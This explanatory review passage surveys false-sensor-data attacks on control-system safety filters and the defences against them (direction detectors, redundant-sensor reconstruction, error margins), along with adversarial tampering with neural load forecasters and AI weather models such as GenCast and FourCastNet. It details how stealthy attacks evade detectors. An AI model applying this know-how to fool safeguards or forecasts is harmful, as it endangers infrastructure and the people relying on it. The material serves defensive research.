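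Because a single high score does not prove an attack, the detector averages the scores over a short period. In the simulation, it averaged the last 0.25 seconds and raised an alarm when the result exceeded 0.9. The attack scored 1 at every moment, and the alarm came after about 0.2 seconds. Random errors of the same size did not trigger the alarm, which is the desired result because those errors did not deactivate the filter.

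The delay is almost entirely the time needed to fill the averaging period, since 0.9 × 0.25 is about 0.23 seconds. By then the false readings have moved the estimate by less than 0.01 units, so the alarm comes long before the car reaches the wall. The pendulum attack also left a clear bias in the residuals, and Arnström and Teixeira suggest that the same kind of detector could pick it up, though they report no test of this.

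The simulation provides little evidence about false alarms because the researchers compared the attack with random errors. A real machine also has errors that persist in one direction without any attack. Suppose the car is driving up a slope that the estimator's equations leave out. The car will be slower than predicted, so its sensors will keep placing it further from the wall than expected. These residuals point towards safety, just as they do in an attack. The score depends on their size as well as their direction, so a slight slope would not trigger the alarm, but a steep one might. Engineers would have to measure how often this happens before relying on the detector.

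Arnström and Teixeira also did not test an attacker who knows about the new detector. To evade it, such an attacker would have to use a weaker or less regular bias, which would make the estimate drift more slowly. The detector would still help, because a slower drift gives the machine more time to finish its manoeuvre or an operator more time to notice. But a persistent bias can keep the average below the 0.9 threshold, and lowering the threshold to catch it would cause more false alarms.

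Researchers have long assumed that attackers adapt to detectors. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that cause no alarms from attacks that cause them at the detector's normal false-alarm rate. Ordinary noise sometimes triggers false alarms, so a long period without alarms can be suspicious. An attacker who matches the normal rate avoids that suspicion.

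A different approach is to warn operators before an attack becomes visible. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) gives an example in which the level in an industrial reactor passes its safety limit before the usual detector raises an alarm. It proposes checking continually whether an undetected attack could take the system from its current condition into an unsafe one. Such a warning doesn't depend on recognizing a particular pattern in the false data, but it shows only that an attack could succeed, not that one is under way. The paper doesn't cover how operators should respond, leaving that to later work.

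### Filters that already allow for noise

Stafström and colleagues tested whether the 2024 attack also works on a filter that keeps an extra margin for ordinary estimation errors. They used a simulated system that is stable by itself.

The researchers first calculated the largest estimation error that noise could cause in normal operation, which was 1.22. A filter that allowed for this error kept the system safe when there was no attack. Under attack, the system moved to the unsafe state that the policy was steering it toward, even though the simulated noise was random rather than the worst possible. The researchers then calculated a limit on the error that an undetected attack could cause, which was 19.37. A filter that allowed for this larger error kept the system safe with and without the attack.

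Under attack, about 14.4 of the 19.37 limit comes from the false readings pushing the estimate. The other 5 or so comes from ordinary noise, which does more harm when the estimator no longer receives true readings to correct itself. Even an attacker who cut off the true readings without pushing the estimate would raise the limit to about four times its normal value, so in this example no alarm threshold could bring the limit under attack down to 1.22.

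Stafström and colleagues also looked for a protection with fewer drawbacks than a larger allowance. They simulated 1,000 randomly generated systems and found that engineers could often set the alarm threshold a quarter below the level that rules out false alarms without causing many. Lowering the threshold reduces only the part of the error that comes from the false readings.

They also redesigned the estimator. An estimator that used no sensor data would be immune to false readings but of little use, so they looked for a compromise. In 100 random systems, their design brought the largest possible error under attack closer to the normal one than a standard estimator did, but its error in normal operation was usually larger.

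This study confirms that the 2024 attack works on a second system and a more cautious filter, but it is not an independent replication, because Arnström is one of its authors. *GUARDIAN* (2026) tests a different kind of filter, which uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the safe set. When an attacker disturbed the measurements in simulation, the standard version let some runs become unsafe, while a version that accounted for uncertainty in the estimate kept every run safe. The same disturbance also caused larger errors in some places than in others, depending on the landmarks the system used to work out its position. A filter can therefore be more cautious in places where a disturbance would cause larger errors.

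Other researchers have cited the attack mainly as a reason to build defences. In 2025, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* cited the original paper, and two other papers cited the follow-up: *Secure Safety Filter*, on flight control, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*.

No one appears to have published a test of the deactivation attack on a physical machine. Arnström and Teixeira used only simulations, as did Stafström and colleagues. Real machines differ from the equations that model them, messages arrive late, and sensors round their values. These differences could make the estimate harder for an attacker to predict, but they could also help the attacker, because engineers have to set a higher alarm threshold to allow for them.

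The closest hardware evidence comes from *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, in which ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) connected a simulated truck to a real vehicle communication network running in real time. False data made the truck's speed deviate by 7.7 km/h while the residual stayed within its normal range. This suggests that message timing and rounding don't necessarily prevent a slow, undetected drift. But the truck had no safety filter, so the test does not show that the drift would have deactivated one. In a separate simulation of an electric car, detectors that compared several sensor channels caught about a quarter of the false data, while those that monitored only the falsified channel caught almost none.

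### Could the attacker do worse directly?

An attacker who can rewrite every sensor reading and see inside the estimator already has extensive access to the machine. This raises the question of why they would feed the filter false data instead of sending a harmful command or switching the filter off.

An attacker who controls the computer that runs a safety filter does not need to deceive the filter, but one who can reach only the network might. Stafström and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a machine runs its filter locally while the controller and estimator run elsewhere on a network. An intruder on that network could send a harmful command, but the filter would block it as long as the state estimate was correct. By falsifying the sensor data, the intruder could get the command past the filter without access to the filter's program.

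Crude false data would trigger the anomaly detector, and the machine could stop or an operator could take over. According to *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), an attacker on an industrial system might prefer stealth to brute force because an undetected attack can do more damage over time and helps the attacker cover their tracks.

Still, the objection has some merit, because an attacker may have easier options. Bao and colleagues made a real humanoid robot collide with an obstacle using only ordinary task requests, with no access to its sensors or software. The attacker needed detailed knowledge of the filter and the surroundings, but for a robot that takes requests from the public, such requests may be a more pressing risk than false sensor data. The deactivation attack matters most for machines whose commands and filter are well protected but whose sensor readings travel over a less secure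 link.

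## Can redundant sensors and wider margins restore the guarantee?

The simulated attacks on the car and the pendulum worked because the attacker could rewrite the readings that the estimator relied on. If an attacker can reach only some of the sensors, the others still give unaltered readings, and a filter can use these even if it doesn't know which ones they are. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) designed a filter on this principle in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*. They assume that the attacker controls at most s of the system's p sensors, and that the set of attacked sensors doesn't change over the period considered. They put no other limit on the attacker, who knows the equations of motion, the true state and the defence, and can make the chosen sensors show anything.

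### Trying every group of sensors

The filter considers every possible answer to the question of which sensors are honest. At each moment it works as follows:

1. Take the sensor readings from the last few moments and the commands sent during that time.
2. Pick a group of p − s sensors and suppose that all of them are honest.
3. Look for a starting state that would have produced all of the group's readings. If there is none, the group contains a false sensor, so discard it.
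4. If there is one, use the equations of motion to calculate the state the system would be in now. This is a *plausible state*.
5. Repeat this for every other group of p − s sensors.
6. Choose the action closest to the requested one that satisfies the barrier condition in every plausible state.

The first five steps are called *secure state reconstruction*. The true state is always among the plausible states, because at least p − s sensors are uncompromised and the filter tries every group of that size. An action that is safe in all the plausible states is therefore safe in the true one. Unlike the detector that checks the direction of the residual, this method doesn't have to detect an attack.

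Suppose the car approaching the wall has two position sensors, at most one of them false, which read −1.0 and −0.5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the filter knows the car's speed is 1. Each group then consists of a single sensor, so both positions are plausible. The barrier condition permits every acceleration from −1 to 0 at −1.0, but only −1 at −0.5, so the filter must brake with full force. The car stops exactly at the wall if it is truly at −0.5, and half a unit before the wall if it is at −1.0, which is inconvenient but safe.

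Watching the car for longer would not reveal which reading is false. The car moves the same way wherever it is on the road, so a reading that is always half a unit off changes exactly as a correct one does.

A third, honest position sensor lets the filter identify the false reading, provided at most one of the three sensors is false. Each group now contains two sensors. If the third sensor reads −0.5, the only group with matching readings is the one with two readings of −0.5, so the filter discards −1.0 and brakes. If it reads −1.0, the filter discards −0.5 and lets the car coast.

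### How much redundancy is enough

Engineers call a system *observable* if its readings over time determine its state. It is *r-sparse observable* if this remains true after removing any r of its sensors. Tan and colleagues use this property to work out what the filter can know when up to s sensors are false:

- If the system is 2s-sparse observable, the true state is the only plausible one.
- If it is only s-sparse observable, there may be several plausible states, but their number is finite.
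- If it is not even s-sparse observable, some attacks leave infinitely many plausible states.

Identifying the true state takes twice as much redundancy because false sensors can both support a wrong state and contradict the right one. Suppose up to s of the p sensors are false, and a candidate state fits the readings of p − s sensors. At least p − 2s of those sensors are uncompromised, so their readings fit both the candidate state and the true one. If any p − 2s sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. The car with two position sensors is 1-sparse observable, and a third sensor makes it 2-sparse observable. A power grid can get a similar assurance by protecting selected meters, but redundancy works without the designer knowing in advance which sensors to trust.

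Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle moving on a flat surface with eight sensors, two for each coordinate of its position and velocity. Three of the sensors gave false readings that matched an invented journey. The filter checked all 56 groups of five sensors and found four plausible states: the true one, the invented one and two mixtures of them. It could not identify the true one, but it kept the vehicle within its limits on position and speed.

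The researchers also proved that, with one false sensor, a designer can guarantee a limit on the vehicle's speed before it sets off, whatever the attacker does. The proof does not cover a limit on position. Along each axis, four sensors provide information about speed, because changes in the position readings also reveal speed, but only two show position. To enforce a position limit, the filter has to wait for the actual readings and look for an action that would keep the vehicle within the limit in every plausible state.

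### A drone with one false reading

These calculations assume that uncompromised sensors are exact. *Secure Safety Filter*, a 2025 paper by Tan, Ames and others, extends the method to noisy sensors. The filter accepts a group of sensors if some state fits their readings to within a known noise limit. Each plausible state becomes a small region instead of a point, and the filter tightens the barrier condition enough to cover the whole region.

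The researchers tested the filter on a four-rotor drone in simulation and in real flights. The drone flew repeatedly between four corner points and had to stay inside a square that extended from −6 to 6 along each axis in simulation and from −3 to 3 in the real flights. The corner points were only 0.3 and 0.2 units inside the square's edges, which left little room for error.

The filter received eight readings, two for each horizontal position coordinate and velocity component. Each test began with an ordinary safety filter and uncorrupted data. The researchers then corrupted one position reading in one of four ways, and later switched on the secure filter while the corruption continued.

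| Corruption of one position reading | Ordinary filter in simulation | Ordinary filter on the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at a constant value | Drone left the square | Drone left the square |
| Scaled down | Drone left the square | Drone left the square |
| Shifted by a constant amount | Drone stayed inside | Drone left the square |
| Random noise added | Drone stayed inside | Drone stayed inside |

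Every time the drone had left the square, it returned and resumed its route after the researchers switched on the secure filter. In the real flights, the shift in the reading was three times as large as in the simulation and the square was half as wide, so the different results for the shifted reading don't mean that the simulation was wrong.

With the shifted reading, the secure filter kept the real drone inside the square but made its path more cautious on one side, probably because a constant shift looks the same as a real change of position, as it did with the car. The filter therefore had to keep both the true and the shifted position inside the square. A fixed or scaled reading is easier to rule out because it doesn't respond to the commands as the drone's position would.

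The hardware test was easier for the filter than a real attack would be. The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own satellite receiver and motion sensors, but the second set of readings was a software copy of the first. The researchers altered one set before it reached the filter. Readings from two independent receivers would have differed slightly even without an attack, and the filter would have had to allow for that.

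The flights show that the filter can run on a real drone and recover from one corrupted reading, but they didn't test it with two separate sets of sensors or with interference at the receiver itself. The researchers call the setup a first step and plan to test both.

### When no action is safe in every plausible state

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the filter can always find an action that is safe in all the plausible states. Suppose a truck is following the car closely, and one reading puts the car just in front of the wall while the other puts it just in front of the truck. The car must brake if the first reading is right, but braking is dangerous if the second is. *Secure Safety Filter* acknowledges that some attacks leave a system at risk whatever it does.

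In the drone tests, the filter's fallback was to command zero velocity. This is reasonable for a drone that can hover, but an aeroplane has no equivalent. With enough redundant sensors to identify the true state, the filter has only one state to consider, so the conflict disappears.

Another option is to discard some of the estimates, which Clark, Li and Zhang proposed in 2020 in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe CPS Under Sensor Faults and Attacks* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as robots and power grids). The designer lists the *fault patterns*, or groups of sensors that might fail together, and assumes that only one pattern occurs. Each pattern has a separate estimator that ignores the sensors in that group. The filter then looks for an action that is safe according to all the estimators.

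If no such action exists, the system compares the conflicting estimates with one that ignores both suspect groups. It drops any estimate that differs too much from this reference. If the conflict continues, it drops the estimates with the largest residuals until it finds an action. With ten fault patterns, this takes up to 55 estimators, ten for the patterns and 45 for the pairs.

Clark and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with two sensors for each position coordinate. One false reading made the robot seem further inside the safe area than it was. The robot entered the danger area with an ordinary filter that used all the sensors, but reached its goal safely with the new filter. The list of fault patterns had only two entries, including the actual attack, and the robot's heading sensor was perfect.

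Dropping estimates makes the filter less likely to get stuck, but the correct estimate could be among those dropped. Clark and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only with a chosen probability, and only if the thresholds and the layout of the safe area meet certain conditions. The journal version, *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* by Zhang, Li and Clark, adds a way to check in advance whether the filter will always find an action. The probability of safety it can guarantee falls as the running time increases.

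The same approach works with a barrier function learned by a neural network. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*, tested a fault-tolerant version on a mobile robot avoiding an obstacle and on a spacecraft approaching another. It kept the system safe under false sensor data, while existing learned filters did not.

### Too many groups to check

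Trying every group of sensors quickly becomes impractical. The number of groups is

p! / ((p − s)! × s!)

If one of eight sensors is false, there are only 8 combinations to check. If five of 11 are false there are 462, and if ten of 40 are false there are about 848 million. The drone model has a time step of a twentieth of a second, so a filter has little time to check them all. Secure state reconstruction is also NP-hard in general, so researchers know of no method that is fast in every case and doubt that one exists.

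*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) identifies cases in which a fast method exists. The method splits the state into parts that evolve separately. For each part, it computes a value from each sensor that can observe that part, then picks the most common value. This gives the right answer if at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each part, because the uncompromised sensors then outnumber the compromised ones.

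With fewer sensors, the false ones can outnumber the correct ones. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* gives an example with 11 sensors, five of them false. Nine sensors can observe each part of the state, so as few as four of those may give correct readings. The filter therefore keeps every value that at least four sensors support, since the true value always has that many.

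For each safety limit, the filter adds up the worst remaining value of every part, because checking which values can occur together would take too long. The resulting state may be impossible, but the true state cannot be worse. In the simulation, this filter kept the system safe, as did slower filters that worked out the exact set of plausible states. Its changes to the requested actions were comparable to theirs but larger.

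### From an error bound to a margin

A filter doesn't need a list of plausible states if it knows how wrong its estimate could be. Suppose the error in the car's position is at most E. The margin, h = −2x₁ − x₂², changes by 2 for each unit of position, so if the speed is correct,

true margin ≥ computed margin − 2E

The filter can replace the computed margin with the reduced margin on the right-hand side. If the estimated position is −1.0 and E is 0.5, the computed margin is 1 and the reduced margin is 0. The filter then brakes with full force, as it did when both positions were plausible. For other systems, the 2 is replaced by a number describing how quickly the margin can change with the state.

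A larger E makes the car stop earlier. The car must stop by the time its estimated distance to the wall falls to E, when its true distance could be anything up to 2E.

*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* combines this kind of margin with the search through groups of sensors. It covers machines with nonlinear equations of motion whose computers read the sensors at regular intervals and hold each command until the next reading. The filter therefore needs two allowances, one for the error in the estimate and one for what happens between readings.

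If any p − 2s honest sensors can locate the past state within a distance δ, then every plausible past state lies within 4δ of the true one. The honest sensors define a region of radius δ that contains the true state, and any group of sensors that passes the check defines another region of the same size that overlaps it. Each region is 2δ across, so every point in one is within 4δ of every point in the other.

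The filter then has to carry the estimate forward to the present. At each step, the possible error grows according to

new error ≤ L × old error + w

where L is the most that the equations can stretch a difference between two states, and w allows for inaccuracies in the equations. The filter converts the final error into an extra margin, as in the car example. If L is greater than 1, a longer calculation needs a wider margin.

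The researchers tested this filter on a simulated vehicle that had to stay within a band six units wide. Two of its five sensors gave false readings, and a remote controller relied on only those two. The readings showed the vehicle following its planned path while it left the band, but adding the filter kept it inside. The filter worked only if the vehicle kept moving, because some groups of three sensors could not determine its state when it stood still or drove exactly along one axis. Stopping may therefore be a poor fallback for such a vehicle, since the filter would lose information about its position.

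All these methods require some sensors that report correctly. The error bounds of Stafström and colleagues apply even when every sensor reading is false, as long as the attack doesn't set off the alarm. In their example, the filter needed an allowance for error about 16 times the normal one to protect against a hidden attack. It needs this allowance all the time because it cannot detect when an attack begins.

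Most of that extra caution reflects errors that could really happen. Stafström and colleagues compared their bound with the largest possible error in 1,000 random systems, using their own estimator. The bound was at most 7% too high for 90% of the systems and at most 44% too high for the rest.

No margin is wide enough for a system that is not stable on its own, such as the car, so Stafström and colleagues suggest adding a local controller to stabilize it. But their example controller uses the true state, so it would need at least some readings that the attacker cannot change.

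*GUARDIAN* and similar filters look for an action that is safe in every state consistent with the current data, instead of using a fixed margin. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* traces this line of work to filters for linear systems with sensors that give false readings.

### Sensors that fail together

The search through groups of sensors works only if the designer chooses s correctly. If s is too low, the filter may discard the true state, and if it is too high, the filter may become very cautious or find no safe action. Choosing s is especially difficult when one event can make several sensors give false readings at once (a *common-cause failure*).

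Suppose the car has two satellite receivers and a laser that measures the distance to the wall, and the designer assumes that at most one of the three is wrong. Someone broadcasts a false satellite signal, as has happened to airliners. Both receivers now put the car at −1.0, while the laser correctly puts it at −0.5. Because the two receivers agree, the filter discards the laser's reading and lets the car coast towards the wall. With only one receiver, the filter would have treated both positions as plausible and braked.

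The sampled-data paper avoids this problem by assuming that the sensors are independent. In the drone study, the eight readings come from only two estimators, each of which normally combines data from a satellite receiver and motion sensors. A false satellite signal at one receiver could therefore corrupt position and velocity readings along both axes, but the drone's guarantee covers only one false reading. If the same false signal reached both receivers, all eight readings could be wrong and still agree.

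Fault patterns describe such failures better. The car's designer could put both receivers in one pattern and the laser in another. One estimator would then ignore the receivers and the other would ignore the laser, so both positions would remain plausible and the filter would brake. To find out which position is correct, the system would need a third source that doesn't depend on satellites or the laser. Without one, Clark and colleagues' method predicts the state from past commands alone, which becomes less accurate over time because no measurement corrects the prediction.

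Adding a different type of sensor helps more than adding another copy of the same one. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) studies vehicles that combine satellite positioning with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A false satellite signal doesn't change LiDAR's measurements of nearby walls. But Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can compromise both types of sensor, so combining them makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

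Even very different sensors may send their readings through the same network or computer, as grid meters do. An intruder there could alter all the readings, leaving the filter no correct ones to find. More sensors would then help only if some of their readings reached the filter by a separate route.

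## Can a false forecast defeat a safeguard that plans ahead?

Some safeguards check actions that take hours to have an effect, so they rely on forecasts, such as how much electricity a city will use tomorrow evening. Forecasts are harder to check than sensor readings. A filter with enough reliable sensors can work out where a car is now, and a second meter can expose a false reading at once, but a false forecast can't be compared with a measurement until the hour it describes. Even then, operators may mistake the tampering for ordinary error, since every forecast is a little wrong.

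### From a forecast to running generators

Grid operators plan ahead because large generators can take hours to start, must then stay on for a minimum time, and can change their output only gradually. The day before, they forecast the *load*, the total power customers will use, for each hour. They then decide which generators will run, a step called *unit commitment*. On the day, they divide the actual load among the running generators. If those generators cannot supply it all, operators must cut off some customers, which is called *load shedding*.

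To allow for forecast errors, operators commit more capacity than the forecast requires. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, set this reserve at 3% of the forecast load in their simulations, so a plan had to satisfy

committed capacity ≥ forecast load + 3% of forecast load

Suppose the true load will be 8,000 MW and the operators commit exactly the required capacity.

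| Forecast load | Reserve | Committed capacity | Result at a true load of 8,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 MW | 240 MW | 8,240 MW | 240 MW to spare |
| 7,500 MW | 225 MW | 7,725 MW | 275 MW short |
| 6,800 MW | 204 MW | 7,004 MW | 996 MW short |

With a forecast of 7,500 MW, the plan passes the check because 7,725 MW is exactly 3% above the forecast. The computed margin is 225 MW, but the true margin is −275 MW. Similarly, the car's filter calculated that there was room in front of the wall when there was none.

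The reserve is a percentage of the forecast, so a falsely low forecast also reduces the reserve meant to cover the error. The reduction is only 15 MW here, though, and a fixed reserve of 240 MW would also have been too small. The larger problem is that a 3% reserve is only large enough for ordinary errors. It covers a forecast that is too low by up to 2.9% of the true load, or 233 MW in this example. The forecasting model that Chen and colleagues used had an average error of 1.58%, about 126 MW at this load, so the reserve would normally be enough.

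### Temperatures altered by a few degrees

Demand for electricity depends on the weather, so programs that predict it use temperature forecasts, usually from an outside service. In 2019, Chen and colleagues studied what could happen if someone altered those forecasts before they reached the program.

The researchers trained a neural network on hourly Swiss load data from January 2015 to May 2017 and temperature forecasts for several Swiss cities. The load was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The simulated attacker could not see inside the network but could submit inputs and observe the resulting forecasts. The researchers note that some commercial forecasting services allow this.

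Altering temperatures by at most 1°F moved some forecasts by more than 500 MW, over 5% of the highest normal load. A real change of 1°F would be unlikely to affect Swiss demand that much. With alterations of up to 5°F, some errors exceeded 1,200 MW, although the temperature curve still looked much like the original. The network had presumably learned a relationship that held for ordinary weather data but not for data chosen to mislead it. Chen and colleagues conclude that an accurate forecasting model is not necessarily robust.

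The researchers then used the false forecasts to plan generation on a simulated 14-bus grid for 122 test days. In the strongest case, the attacker could alter temperatures by up to 5°F and used knowledge of the grid's layout to choose which local forecasts to falsify. The grid had to shed load on more than 100 days, compared with none when the forecasts were clean. Falsifying the forecast for a single bus was enough to cause load shedding on over 40 days. The grid had 15,500 MW of generating capacity, more than one and a half times the yearly peak load, but too many generators were off when they were needed.

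Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, used a simpler grid with seven generators and no limits on its lines. When they altered temperatures by up to 4°F to make forecasts too low, the grid shed load on 27% to 31% of days over ten weeks, and on most days the running generators could not raise their output as fast as demand rose. Forecasts that were too high led operators to run generators they didn't need, and on some days the extra cost was four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000.

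These simulations probably overstate the danger to a well-run grid. The simulated operators planned once, the day before, and could neither start another generator nor import power when the load was higher than expected. The planning program also left out the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the sudden loss of any single component. The simpler simulation had a 1,500 MW generator, and a grid that must survive its loss needs far more than 240 MW in reserve. Such a grid could absorb a forecast error of 1,000 MW, but it would then have little reserve left if a generator failed. Chu and colleagues found a similar hidden weakness when they falsified meter readings.

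An attacker can also corrupt a load forecast by tampering with the historical loads from which the model learns, an attack considered in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025). If someone lowers some of these values, the model learns to expect too little demand, even when its weather data are correct. Researchers have also attacked forecasts of solar power, wind power and grid inertia (the grid's resistance to sudden changes in frequency). According to *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), they have studied attacks on electricity price forecasts much less, though factories use these forecasts to decide when to run their machines.

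### Restarting a grid after an outage

A grid recovering from a blackout has less room for error. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) simulated a local network of 123 buses that faults had split into four *microgrids*, small networks that restart from their own power sources. A planning program used load forecasts to decide which switches to close at each stage. Load is difficult to forecast after a blackout because appliances that have been off all start together. In the study's model, homes reconnected in the morning at first draw 2.33 times their normal power.

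The researchers falsified the forecasts for seven buses by altering a few of the weather values used to produce them. They then checked whether each stage of the resulting plan would work with the true loads. One microgrid restarted, but the other three failed at the second or third stage. In the worst case, 81% of the load stayed without power. The false forecasts did not change the order in which the plan closed the switches, so an operator who checked only the sequence would not have noticed the attack.

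The microgrid that did worst failed because its true load at the second stage was 2,844 kW, less than 1% above the 2,822 kW the plan allowed for. A similar error at the first stage had done no harm because the most flexible power sources could still change their output freely. From the second stage on, the study limited how much those sources could change their output at once, to keep the frequency stable.

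An unaltered forecast can easily be wrong by 1%, so a plan this fragile might fail without any attack. Chao and colleagues did not account for this because they assumed that the unaltered forecasts were accurate. Their result is therefore weaker evidence of how much damage an attacker would add than of the need for more slack in restoration plans.

### False observations in AI weather models

An attacker could also corrupt the weather forecast itself by falsifying the observations that go into it. This possibility has received more attention since weather services began adopting AI models, which learn from past weather instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere.

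Both kinds of model need a description of the current weather to start from. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces one by combining observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a recent short-range forecast, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The result is a state estimate for the whole atmosphere.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested GenCast, a Google model that they describe as the leading AI weather system at the time. For 100 densely populated places around the world, they tried to make the model predict extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead. They succeeded by altering what they describe as less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is less than a single satellite contributes, though in practice they made tiny changes across the whole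 grid of weather data. On average, adding about 0.08% to the normal noise was enough for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain.

The researchers could also hide real events. When they altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the predicted rain disappeared from the region the storm was about to hit. In the altered forecast, the storm rained out over the sea and weakened, which looked plausible. They also moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. Their attempt to hide the European heatwave of 2006 was less convincing because it produced predicted temperatures of only 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably question.

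Imgrund and colleagues then tested whether a statistical check could detect the false data. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise was constant and exactly known. Even so, the check caught at most 3.07% of the alterations, and only 0.2% of those that created false rain. It measured only the total amount of noise. A check that looked for a pattern in the changes might do better, as the direction detector did for the simulated car, but they did not test one.

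The attack rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which is realistic for GenCast and many similar models because their developers have published them. For a secret model, the attacker would have to learn from its responses, and Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 trials would take about 500 days if the model produced one forecast every 12 hours.

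The second assumption is that the attacker can change the data after the weather service has combined them. Someone who controlled a satellite could change only its own measurements, which the service would then combine with many others. The researchers argue that the changes they allowed were smaller than an average satellite's influence, but they did not run any false satellite data through the combining step. The attacker would also have to keep falsifying data as new forecasts replaced the old ones.

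In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked another AI model, FourCastNet, also with full knowledge of it. They pushed its 24-hour temperature forecast towards the conditions it would otherwise have predicted for five days ahead. Across all 20 weather variables, their changes were smaller overall than random noise that the model tolerates. But the main version of the attack altered only temperature, and those changes were on average about two and a half times as large as the noise. A version confined to South America changed the forecast there but only partly reached its target, possibly because the model mixes in information from neighbouring regions.

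ECMWF has run an AI weather model operationally alongside its physics-based model since February 2025, and Imgrund and colleagues reported that the US weather agency NOAA was preparing to adopt AI models too. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes extending ECMWF's machine-learning forecasts to six weeks ahead, though these are still experimental. In November 2026, ECMWF announced real-time AI forecasts made directly from observations, without the combining step. Imgrund and colleagues had warned that such systems would let an attacker calculate how changing a single observation would affect the forecast, which would remove the need for their second assumption.

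These two studies measured changes in weather forecasts. To cause a power shortage, false observations would also have to distort the load forecast and leave grid operators with too little reserve, and neither study simulated those steps.

### A shield that simulates the next step

The reserve check compares two totals, but some newer safeguards simulate how each action would affect the whole grid. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes one for an AI policy that operates a grid by switching lines. The safeguard, called a shield, reads the loading of every line, the output and limits of the generators, the loads, and the grid's current layout. It then simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its limit, the shield blocks the action and leaves the grid as it is.

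Malik tested the shield on a simulated 14-bus grid that had lost a line. An ordinary AI policy kept the grid running for about 50 of 200 steps without the shield and 158 with it. A policy that chose among broader strategies lasted all 200 steps with the shield. Even when the shield had correct data, the peak line load under the ordinary policy averaged 114% of the limit. Doing nothing is not always safe when a line has just failed. On a larger grid, the ordinary policy lasted all 200 steps without the shield, so the shield added little there. The paper still contains placeholder text for its figures, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

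Malik presents the shield's protection as independent of the quality of the AI policy, but it still depends on the quality of the data. The tests ran in the simulator Grid2Op. According to its documentation, its look-ahead function combines the last known layout of the grid with forecasts of load and generation. The simulator's planning guide, *Model Based / Planning methods*, warns users who supply their own forecasts that poor ones will produce useless results.

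Suppose the simulation predicts that an action will load a line to 95% of its limit, so the shield allows it. If all loads and generator outputs turn out to be 6% higher than forecast, the flow on the line in the linear model of the grid will also be about 6% higher, or 100.7% of its limit. The 98% threshold protects against forecasts that are about 2% too low across the grid, but not against errors as large as those Chen and colleagues produced.

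A false report about which lines are connected could do more harm, because the shield would calculate the flows for the wrong grid. Malik did not test the shield with either kind of false input. Extra meters could help the shield determine the current loads and layout, but they could not show what the loads will be at the next step.

### Planning for a forecast that may be false

Operators can compare several forecasts. Suppose three independent services predict loads of 8,050, 7,950 and 6,800 MW, and the last figure is false. If the operators use the middle value and add 3%, they commit about 8,190 MW, which covers a true load of 8,000 MW. With only two forecasts, they cannot tell which is false and have to plan for the higher one, just as the car had to brake when its two position sensors disagreed. If the higher forecast is the false one, they spend money on capacity they don't need, but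 no one loses power.

The forecasts have to come from separate data as well as separate programs. Chen, Tan and Zhang tested three kinds of neural network that used temperature forecasts, each with an average error below 2% on clean data. When the temperatures were altered by up to 4°F, the errors rose to between 9% and 13%. The researchers tailored the alterations to each network, so the test does not show that one set of false temperatures would mislead all three. But three programs that share a weather service could all fail together if its data were false.

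Weather services could compare AI forecasts with physics-based ones in a similar way. Imgrund and colleagues warn against limiting the comparison to cases where the AI model predicts an extreme event, because an attacker who hides a storm would never trigger it. Running both models all the time would avoid that problem, but a disagreement would not show which forecast was wrong, since the AI model sometimes predicts extreme events earlier and more accurately. Both models may also start from the same false observations, although changes designed to mislead one might have little effect on the other.

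Plausibility limits can catch larger errors. ECMWF monitors incoming observations for anomalies, as Snell describes in *Behind every forecast* (2026). Such checks typically compare an observation with its neighbours, with earlier values and with the best current estimate. A temperature forecast a few degrees off would probably pass them.

The effect of those changes on the load forecast may be easier to spot. A forecast of 6,800 MW when the true load will be 8,000 MW is 15% too low, but it still lies within the normal Swiss range of 6,500 to 9,500 MW. A single year-round limit would therefore miss it, while one based on the hour, the season and recent demand would have a better chance of catching it.

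Engineers can also limit how strongly the forecast responds to its inputs. For example, if they can show that the forecast never changes by more than 50 MW per degree, altering every temperature by up to 5 degrees cannot change it by more than 250 MW. Training a model on deliberately altered data can make it less sensitive, but Imgrund and colleagues expect this to take too much computation for large weather models or to make them less accurate.

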